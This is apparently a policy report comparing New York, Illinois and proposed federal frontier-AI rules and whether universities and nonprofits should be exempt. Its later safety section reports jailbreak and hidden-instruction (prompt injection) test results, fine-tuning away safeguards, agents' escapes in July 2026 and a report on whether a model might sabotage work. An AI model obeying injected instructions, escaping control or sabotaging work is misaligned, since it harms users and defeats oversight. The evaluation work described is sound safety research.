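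| Exempt activity | Academic research | Academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models"; no limit for Empire AI |
| Who takes on the duties when a developer gives up all rights in a model | The new owner | No rule |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of the training cost | $1 million |

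The exemption mattered far more under the original 2025 bill, which required a yearly outside audit and barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a training run worth $360 million, like those of developers A and B, the fine for a first violation could have reached $18 million.

It is less clear whether a university with donated chips would have needed the exemption. The bill valued computing at market prices, which suggests that gifts counted. But it defined compute cost as the cost "incurred to pay for compute", so a university that had paid nothing could have argued that it had none.

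The 2026 wording is narrower. A university that trains a general-purpose model to study how such models reason is clearly doing research "regarding artificial intelligence models". A university that trains one mainly for its chemists to use has a weaker claim, although designing the model could itself count as AI research.

The exemption also covers only New York universities, while the act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. If MIT posted a frontier model online, it would have duties under the act because New Yorkers could download the model, but Columbia could release an identical model without those duties.

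An out-of-state university might challenge this distinction in court. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the US Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly state residents. The Court held that the constitutional ban on discrimination against interstate commerce protects nonprofits as well as businesses. The challenge might fail, though, because releasing a model for free is further from ordinary commerce than running the summer camp in that case.

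### Did the sponsors explain the difference?

The sponsors' public statements explain why they might want to spare universities, but not why the two states made different choices. The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols* reported that Andrew Gounardes, the New York bill's Senate sponsor, wanted it to balance safety with innovation and apply only to companies spending over $100 million on training. The article also said academic institutions would be exempt, which describes a broader exemption than the clause provides. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) again said the act targeted the largest AI developers.

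Illinois, like New York, aimed its law at the largest developers, so the target doesn't explain the difference in exemptions. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* presents the act as a law for those developers and gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the models it covers. The legislative findings don't explain the difference either. New York's findings praise the state's "remarkable public and private universities", much as California's do, but give no reason for exempting them.

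The way Illinois passed its law may better explain why it has no university exemption. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws, so its drafters presumably knew of New York's exemption. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first full draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), on May 11. It already had the $500 million revenue test and no university clause. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, and it cleared both chambers on May 29. Universities had 18 days to ask for an exemption, and none was close to training a model large enough to need one.

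The AI Alliance (2025), writing on behalf of open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, warned New York legislators that the original bill would act as "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models". It objected mainly that people who publish a model can't foresee or control what others do with it. New York never added an open-source exemption, but the 2026 rewrite removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which addressed much of the objection.

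### What is Empire AI?

Empire AI gives New York researchers access to the kind of computing that AI companies use. The RAISE Act takes its definitions from the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024). That program sets up an institute, which is a state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo, and a consortium, which is the nonprofit corporation that builds and manages the facility.

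Empire AI's *Who We Are* lists ten members:

- Columbia University, Cornell University and New York University;
- the state and city university systems, SUNY and CUNY;
- Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester;
- the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai;
- the Flatiron Institute.

The Flatiron Institute is the only member of Empire AI that isn't a college or university. It is the research arm of the Simons Foundation, a private charity whose gift paid for Empire AI's first machine.

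The project has more than $500 million in public and private funding, according to SUNY. Its second machine, Beta, cost $40 million, and the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) calls it the country's most powerful computer for academic research. But a machine with a few hundred current chips would need about ten years to train a frontier model. The exemption is more likely to matter for the third phase, Gamma, which should start operating in late summer 2028, according to the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). Training a frontier model would take about $180 million of computing at the rental rate used earlier, so Gamma could conceivably do it if the members gave one project much of the machine.

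Governor Kathy Hochul described Empire AI as aiming for good, not profit, according to BTPM's *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB's North Campus* (2026). Its exemption doesn't depend on that aim, or even on doing research. The state also expects businesses to take part. Under the New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024), the state's development corporation must publish a yearly report from May 2027 with a list of the institute's private-sector partners and the number of small businesses with access to the supercomputer.

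Using Empire AI's chips doesn't make a business exempt, because the clause covers only the consortium and the institute. A start-up that trained a frontier model on those chips would be the developer and have the usual duties. The same would be true of the Flatiron Institute, because it can't use the university clause. The gap is that the consortium could itself train a model for a corporate partner and be exempt even if the model were a commercial product. The partner would have duties only if it counted as having "initiated the training".

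### What counts as academic research?

The act doesn't define academic research, so universities would have to rely on the ordinary meaning until a court or the regulator clarifies it. The words "to the extent" help them, because a university with a commercial sideline would lose the exemption only for the sideline. The EU's research exemption is stricter, because it requires science to be the model's sole purpose.

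Publishing weights alongside a paper is normal academic practice and probably stays within New York's exemption. A university that sells access to the model would probably fall outside the exemption and have the act's usual duties. A free public chatbot is harder to classify, since the university might run it partly to collect research data and partly as a service.

Before the governor signed the act, Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, argued that its university clause was too ambiguous to protect partnerships with industry, and that this threatened Empire AI (*AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, amNewYork). The 2026 rewrite dealt with Empire AI but did not resolve the broader ambiguity. A sponsored project still looks like academic research if professors choose the questions and can publish the results, but it looks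 more like contract work if the sponsor sets the specifications and takes exclusive rights.

Few partnerships would have to settle this, because most use or lightly adapt a company's existing model, which doesn't make the university a frontier developer. Miller also warned that models would have to wait for government approval, but the bill as introduced had no approval process.

It is unclear whether the exemption for universities in New York State covers their partnerships with universities in other states. Suppose Columbia and MIT train a model together and each contributes 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Neither reaches 10^26 alone, but the act's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the partnership could be a frontier developer. A court might exempt Columbia and leave MIT responsible for the model, even though MIT did only half of the training.

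### The missing transfer rule

The 2025 bill covered the case where an exempt university sells its model. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, the new owner became the large developer and took on the duties from then on. Without such a rule, a company could avoid the duties by having a university train a model under the exemption and then buying it.

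The rule would have been easy to avoid, because it applied only if the seller kept none of the rights. American universities usually license their inventions instead of selling them. A university that gave its spin-out company an exclusive licence would have kept ownership, so the duties would not have passed to the company.

The rewritten act has no transfer rule, and its definition of a frontier developer doesn't cover a company that buys a finished model, because that company hasn't trained it. The company could sell access to the model without publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. Further training would make the company a frontier developer only if it used more than 10^26 operations of its own, assuming that New York's courts read the definition in the way that best fits the same words in California's law.

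The sale may fall outside the university's exemption, since selling a model to a company does not seem to be academic research. The university would then owe a release report, because the sale would count as deployment. But it would no longer control the model, and the company that bought it would have no duties.

New York's legislators did consider changes of ownership elsewhere in the act. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state, listing its owners and contacts, and renew it when a model's ownership changes. That requirement doesn't make the buyer a frontier developer. The transfer rule probably disappeared when New York replaced its 2025 definitions with California's, which have no equivalent.

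### What Illinois offers researchers instead

The enacted Illinois law doesn't exempt any type of institution, but it makes one small concession to research. In California and New York, giving someone a model mainly for "developing or evaluating" it doesn't count as deployment. The Illinois exclusion covers "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model", and "researching" was already in the first draft.

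The concession removes only the release report, so a university that shares a model with other researchers still has the law's other duties.

The research must also be about the model. A linguist who studies how the model handles grammar is researching it, while an economist who uses it to sort survey answers is only using it. A licence limited to studying the model might qualify, but posting the weights for anyone to download wouldn't, since many people will download them for other reasons. Much research on the model would already count as "evaluating" it in the other two states, so the extra word doesn't add much.

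Illinois is slightly riskier for academics in another respect. Its first draft, like the other states' laws, treated people as frontier developers only if they had used or intended to use enough computing power themselves. The enacted version covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the computing used in the original training run. The natural reading is still that the person must use that much computing power, but a university that fine-tunes a company's frontier model has less explicit protection than it would in California or New York.

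Illinois may also have left its public universities out of its act by accident. Both states' definitions of a "person" end with "any other nongovernmental organization", the same words that would probably have left the University of California out of SB 1047. The Illinois act therefore covers Northwestern and the University of Chicago, which are private, but probably not the University of Illinois. SUNY and CUNY probably didn't need New York's exemption for the same reason, so the two states differ mainly over private universities.

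### How much is the exemption worth?

New York's exemption frees a small private college only from the light duties that apply to developers below the revenue threshold, and the act sets no fine for violating those duties. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has some oversight of smaller developers because its whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer. The act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who report violations in good faith. New York's 2025 bill would have protected employees of large developers, but the rewritten act has no whistleblower section.

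The exemption matters most to private universities with billions of dollars in revenue, such as Columbia, Cornell and NYU. Without the exemption, a university like these that trained a frontier model would need a safety framework and would have to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. It would also have to pay a share of the regulator's costs and file the disclosure statement, and it could be fined $1,000 for each day the statement was missing.

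A rich private university in Illinois has no such relief. If it trained a single frontier model, it would help pay for the regulator alongside companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It would have more time to prepare for the framework and audit duties, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

### Developers A and B in and outside New York

Suppose people in both states can download the weights published by Developer A, the private university with $5 billion in yearly revenue, and Developer B, the nonprofit with $30 million. The Illinois act is less explicit than New York's about its geographic reach, but it probably covers a model that a developer makes available online in Illinois.

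| | New York's law | Illinois's law |
|---|---|---|
| A, if in New York | Exempt as far as it is doing academic research on AI models | Duties of a large frontier developer |
| A, if elsewhere | Duties of a large frontier developer | Duties of a large frontier developer |
| B, wherever it is | Light duties and no fine under the main penalty clause | Light duties and no fine under the main penalty clause |

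If A is in New York, it avoids that state's filings, fees and fines. It still has to do most of the safety work, because it must write a framework for California and, from 2028, one for Illinois that an outside auditor will check. The exemption would help A more if A never released the model and only studied it on its own servers in New York. The other states' laws probably wouldn't apply then, and A would have no duties under any of the three.

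The university clause does not help B, although B's revenue is less than 1% of A's. B's position has still improved since 2025. The original bill would have exempted A for its research but could have subjected B to every duty and a first fine of up to $18 million, more than half its yearly income. Today B could avoid New York's remaining duties only if the Empire AI consortium trained the model instead.

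## Why did the US federal government leave open-weight models out of its testing framework?

The White House has not publicly explained why its 2026 testing framework leaves out open-weight models. The most likely reason is that it wants American companies to publish models that can compete with China's. Open models were also less capable than the best closed ones, but that reason weakens as they improve. Officials were reportedly considering a change within days. Members of Congress have proposed binding rules that would exempt developers with low revenue, whether or not they publish their weights.

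### Federal policy before 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The order had no exemption for open-weight models. Its model-reporting duty may not have covered universities, though, because it applied to "companies", while the duty to report large computing clusters also named individuals and other organisations.

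The order also required the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's report, published in July 2024, looked at marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that posed by existing models and other tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

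In January 2025, in Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The department exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreign buyers could download the better model instead.

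President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the export rule, just before companies had to comply. Two months later, his administration moved from tolerating open models to promoting them. Its AI Action Plan included a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) reported the plan called for developers to make such models freely available worldwide.

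### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. The order states that this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

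Companies may still feel they have little choice but to take part in the review. In the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reports that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

The government had also just shown that it could use other powers. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic announced on June 12 that an export-control directive had barred foreign nationals from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Applying the order was so complex that Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

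That kind of intervention wouldn't work well on an open model. US export controls generally don't apply to published technology, so, as in the EU, the government has the most influence over an open model before its release.

### What the framework covers

On August 4 the White House went over the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It has not published the text, so most public information about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

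Ramkumar's sources said the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art benchmark results in cybersecurity and hacking, and exempts American open-weight models. The sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. Three people gave the same account of the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

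The sources for Axios' *Scoop* added several details:

- A covered model must also pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define that or "state-of-the-art".
- Nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them.
- During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it.
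- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

No separate rule for universities or nonprofits is publicly known. The framework would apparently cover a university that sold access to a closed model with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, but not a company that released the weights of an equally capable model. By contrast, the EU's safety duties apply to systemic-risk models whether or not they are open.

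### Why exempt open models?

Competition with China is the most convincing explanation, although it is partly an inference. Dahlkamp and colleagues say the administration wanted to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the US lost the technology race to China. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models after the recent attention to Chinese ones, which would be consistent with the 2025 plan.

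A review of American open models also wouldn't affect their Chinese competitors. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese open models. This is a better reason to deal with foreign models separately than to exempt American ones from a voluntary review that lasts at most 30 days.

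Dahlkamp and colleagues also note that open models did not yet match the best American closed models. But the framework's capability test already leaves out open models that aren't state-of-the-art, so the exemption matters only for those good enough to pass that test. The capability gap may explain why officials saw no urgency, but not why they needed an exemption.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months at hacking and related tasks. If that lag holds, anyone could download a model with abilities that the government had thought worth reviewing about half a year earlier. Open models might therefore become more dangerous every year even if they are never state-of-the-art.

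Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had a clear interest in the exemption. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the August meeting, according to the Daily Signal article *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites sources who said that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings and that open-source models came up. The timing suggests that Nvidia may have influenced the exemption, but there is no public evidence that Huang asked for it or that Nvidia changed the text.

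The review procedure suits a company with a locked-down server better than a public project. A volunteer group or a consortium of universities would struggle to limit and log everyone's access for a month, which is a practical reason to adapt the procedure for such developers. This reason doesn't apply to a company like Nvidia, which can control access to its unreleased weights as well as any closed developer can.

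### Objections and a possible extension

The critics named in early reports mostly objected to the secrecy, not the exemption. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" to regulate such important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute saw good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the program works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

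In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. These developers therefore can't check how the exemption defines "open", including whether it covers a model with a research-only licence or one that a company sells as a closed service for six months before posting the weights.

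An exemption could be a disadvantage for some developers. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) notes that the testing gap had begun to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing between AI suppliers. A cautious bank might prefer a closed model that the government had tested.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell's sources said officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. On August 13 PYMNTS relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News, and officials do not appear to have announced a decision on open models since then.

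### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of binding federal rules in June 2026. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), follows the state laws closely and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It has no exemption for academic or open-source developers, but it excludes every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, a limit that the state laws don't have, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

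| Revenue with affiliates, previous calendar year | Main duties for a developer that trains a frontier model |
|---|---|
| $50 million or less | None |
| Above $50 million, up to $500 million | Publish a release report and report safety incidents |
| Above $500 million | The same, plus a public safety framework and an outside audit every six months |

The $50 million limit would exempt most small nonprofits, but a medium-sized one would be worse off than under the state laws. The draft's fines of up to $1 million apply to every covered developer, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A nonprofit with $60 million in revenue could face a heavy fine for a missing release report. The states' main penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

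The definition of a safety incident could also cause problems for open developers. It includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even if no one is hurt. People who download an open model can often remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. Read literally, the draft might require the developer to report each such case within 15 days of discovering it.

The draft's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a mistake. It covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so a nonprofit that a company controlled directly might not count as its affiliate. The company could then have the nonprofit train and publish its models, and the nonprofit's duties would depend only on its own revenue. The state laws avoid this by counting direct control.

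The draft lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first offered a frontier model through its website and posted the weights a year later would probably have to publish a new release report. If it were a large developer, the government could also order an extra audit. The clause doesn't ban or delay open release, and it adds little for a developer that publishes the weights on the first day, because any first deployment requires a report.

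The clause is slightly circular because a release counts only if it makes a risk assessment necessary. The Commerce Department could write criteria for when an assessment is necessary.

The draft offers academics resources instead of an exemption. It would give the National AI Research Resource a permanent legal basis and fund AI research at universities outside the top 100 for research spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It would also require officials to consult academics and the open-source community each year on whether to update the definitions.

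### What would happen to the state laws?

The draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most. New York's university exemption would matter much less, because a rich university there would have the same new federal duties as any other large developer.

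Some state duties might survive. The draft leaves states free to regulate what happens "upon or after" deployment, including distribution. A state could argue that its release report requirement regulates deployment, since it applies only when a developer makes a model available. The duty to write a safety framework would be harder to defend this way, because it also covers testing and security before release.

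The ban on state laws and the federal transparency and audit duties would all expire after three years. If Congress didn't renew them, the states could presumably enforce their own laws again. The Cato Institute worries that the three-year limit would make the system unstable. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected to displacing state laws at all, according to ArcaMax. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a much broader ten-year ban.

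### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors turned the draft's frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of the same broader plan. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the bill sets duties according to the developer's size and would let officials raise the thresholds.

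The main change for universities is a spending test. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* summary, a developer would count as large only if, over the previous 36 months, its revenue had exceeded $50 million and it had spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A university's tuition and hospital income would therefore no longer be enough to put it in the large tier. Donated chips probably wouldn't count towards the $1 billion, because the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines that spending as "amounts paid or incurred".

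Neither proposal was close to becoming law in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. Any bill that this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

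### Developers A and B under the federal measures

Developer A is a private university with $5 billion in yearly revenue, and Developer B is a nonprofit with $30 million. Each used 2 × 10^26 operations of donated computing to train an open-weight model.

| Measure | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, as described in August | Exempt | Exempt |
| White House framework, if extended to frontier-level open models | Voluntary review if the model is capable enough | Voluntary review if the model is capable enough |
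| Great American AI Act draft | All duties of a large frontier developer | No duties, unless donated computing counts as revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not a large frontier developer | Probably not a large frontier developer |

The draft Great American AI Act would require A to have an audit every six months, while Illinois requires one a year. If the auditor later found A's safeguards were no longer adequate, A would have seven days to tell the government what it planned to do. It could withdraw its own copy of the model or publish a safer version, but it couldn't change the copies other people had downloaded.

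Whether the draft's requirements apply to B would depend on its accounts. Like California's law, the draft doesn't define gross revenue, so B's donated computing might count and raise its revenue to $390 million. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If B received the computing in 2027 and published the model that December, its 2026 revenue of $30 million would keep it below the limit. If B waited until January 2028 and the computing counted as revenue, it would owe a release report and could be fined up to $1 million for each day the report was missing.

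## Is a model less dangerous when its developer is not a business?

A model is probably no less dangerous when its developer is not a business. It can do the same damage whoever trained it, and published tests don't show that universities and nonprofits make safer models than companies do. Their models pose little catastrophic risk today mostly because they are less capable, but that may not be true of a model large enough to cross a legal threshold. Cost and academic freedom are better arguments for an exemption, but they apply much more to the EU's rules than to the state laws.

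### Does the profit motive make developers careless?

A company that competes for customers has a reason to release its model before a rival does, even if that means less testing. A university loses no sales by testing for another six months. It also rarely runs a product with hundreds of millions of users, so a fault in its model is less likely to disrupt thousands of businesses at once.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, support part of this argument. They want laws to regulate organisations instead of individual models, because much of the danger lies in how a developer guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its models internally. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. None of the noncommercial developers discussed so far spends that much, so the clause would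 leave them out regardless of their noncommercial status. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

A developer's motive can affect how carefully it works, but not what a model can do once it is finished. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports testing the Swiss universities' updated model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The 70-billion-parameter version got 56.7% right, and Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size, got 57.1%.

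Noncommercial developers also face pressures, such as grant conditions, conference deadlines and national prestige. The Apertus team's risk checklist marks one test, of how people relate to the chatbot, as "not completed in time". The omission has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it shows that a project without customers can still run out of time for testing.

Universities also face a trade-off between safety and usefulness. According to *K2-Horizon*, MBZUAI's newest flagship wrongly refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, K2-V2, and its average score for handling them rose from 0.64 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. But its score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 0.97 to 0.92, and its score on cybersecurity and privacy fell from 0.91 to 0.83. Companies make similar trade-offs to please customers, and a university that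 wants people to use its model has much the same incentive.

Nonprofit status doesn't even rule out commercial competition, since a nonprofit can control a company, as OpenAI's foundation does.

### Are noncommercial models safer in tests?

The best direct comparison comes from MBZUAI, which ran its largest K2-Horizon model and three Chinese companies' open-weight models through the same 311 tasks. Each model worked as an agent with a browser, files and a command line inside a sealed environment. In 254 of the tasks, someone tried to make the model do harm by asking directly, building up to a harmful request over several turns, or hiding instructions in a web page or file the agent would read.

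| Result | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no usable help, all harmful tasks | 58% | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Gave no usable help, hidden instructions only | 38% | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Completed harmless tasks | 86% | 77% | 90% | 86% |

The university's model, K2-Horizon, was about as safe as the least safe company model. The hidden-instruction test had only 40 tasks, so small differences there mean little, but the gap between K2-Horizon and GLM-5.2 across all the harmful tasks is more meaningful. It was widest on direct requests for malicious changes to files, of which K2-Horizon refused 30% and GLM-5.2 refused 85%. MBZUAI's researchers conclude that their model recognises explicitly harmful words better than harmful actions.

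Tests of Apertus also gave mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that harmful requests and human-written jailbreaks succeeded 29% of the time on the larger Apertus model and 21% of the time on a small Olmo 3 model from the nonprofit Ai2. Among company models, the rate was 39% for Llama 3.3 but under 2% for a small Qwen model from Alibaba. The two company models' rates differ from each other more than either differs from the noncommercial models' rates, so knowing whether a developer is a business would not help much in predicting the result.

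MBZUAI's researchers write that their results don't support letting any K2-Horizon model work as an agent unattended or with broad powers, but the university released the weights under a licence that lets anyone do so. Its lack of a profit motive did not prevent the release, though a company might have done the same.

### How thoroughly do they look for catastrophic risks?

Testing whether an open model refuses harmful requests reveals little about its catastrophic risk, since users can remove its safeguards. A developer needs to know what the model could do without those safeguards. Among the large noncommercial models, Apertus has the most thorough published safety process. It is also the most relevant model here, since further training has taken its 70-billion-parameter version to roughly three-quarters of the EU's compute threshold.

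The Apertus team made versions of each candidate model with the refusals removed and tested whether they could help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes. A safety lead then recommended for or against release, and one risk that was both likely and severe could block it. Three outside organisations also got early access: the security firm Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, and Spiez Laboratory, a federal centre that specialises in nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

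The altered models produced realistic-looking weapon recipes, but none of the recipes examined was complete enough to follow, and none added to what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models much less useful for attacks than other common open-weight models. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited capability.

That defence would be weaker for a more capable successor. The weapons tests assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, and did not cover making biological weapons because of the equipment required. Xu and colleagues consider such tests important for frontier models but not a priority for a medium-sized one. This is reasonable for Apertus today, but a university that trained a frontier model would need to test much more extensively.

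The other projects published less on these risks. MBZUAI graded 16,458 chat responses from each model, but its evaluation excluded deception, persuasion, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Olmo 3* includes the same multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that the Apertus team used. That test can't show whether a model would help someone carry out a real project.

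Leading companies test for this more directly. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, and Anthropic then tightened its safeguards. It has since published separate risk reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites one on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. Companies also use outside testers. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), researchers with access to a pre-release version ran 10,080 test prompts and confirmed 87 unsafe responses.

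This comparison is partly unfair, because the companies have more dangerous models to test and far more money. More testing also doesn't guarantee safety, as the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in July 2026 showed. But an exemption for noncommercial developers would matter only if one of them built a model at the companies' scale, and no university or nonprofit has published the kind of testing such a model would need.

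### Are universities secure enough?

Universities are harder to secure than most companies because they have many visitors, students and outside collaborators, and their departments often run their own systems. In the British government's 2025 survey of cybersecurity breaches, 91% of higher education institutions had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 74% of large businesses. The figures show that universities are frequent targets, but they don't prove that universities have weaker defences, because most such attacks are phishing emails and an institution that looks harder will find more of them.

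A more serious problem occurred in May 2020, when intruders used stolen logins to break into several European research supercomputers. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, where the Apertus team later trained its models, closed outside access after detecting malicious activity, as did the Jülich research centre in Germany, now home to the JUPITER supercomputer. On some machines the attackers apparently wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but the same kind of access could let someone copy an unreleased model.

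The security measures that Xu and colleagues describe mostly protect the network rather than the weights. After the team's web downloads led internet providers to block a shared address, engineers built a filter that checks every download against several lists of malicious sites. It rejected fewer than 0.01% of downloads in its first full run. The team also ran model-written code in isolated environments, away from the training machines.

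Anthropic said in 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable models, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. An open developer has less reason to spend money on such controls, since it plans to give the weights away. But if its tests found a dangerous capability and it cancelled the release, it would have weights worth stealing on a machine shared with hundreds of other researchers.

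Open developers also find it harder to learn about incidents because they can't trace misuse of downloaded weights to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The Apertus team partly makes up for this by requiring people to accept a usage policy before they download the models, which also gives it a way to send them updates. User reports showed that the first Apertus broke down in long conversations, a problem the team's tests had missed. Developers could learn of dangerous incidents this way too, but only from people willing to report them.

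### Can universities and nonprofits afford to comply?

The cost of compliance is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but it could be substantial for models near the EU's lower threshold. Nobody has a reliable figure. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and instead experiments with asking chatbots to act as compliance officers.

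As a rough calculation, suppose a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads. The light state duties might take one person one month. The heavier state duties, or the EU's duties for systemic-risk models, might take four people a full year, plus $1 million for outside testing or auditing. The table compares these assumed costs with the cost of the cheapest training run that each set of rules would cover, using the rental rate applied earlier to Apertus.

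| Duties | Assumed yearly cost | Smallest covered run | Compliance as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light state duties | about $20,000 | $180 million | 0.01% |
| Duties of a large frontier developer in the states | $2 million | $180 million | 1% |
| EU duties for a systemic-risk model | $2 million | $18 million | 11% |

The first two shares would stay modest even if the assumptions were badly wrong. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier draft of California's law, estimates that a training run at the state threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, which would roughly double both shares. If compliance also cost five times as much, the heavier state duties would come to about a tenth of the training cost. That would be a substantial expense, but those duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

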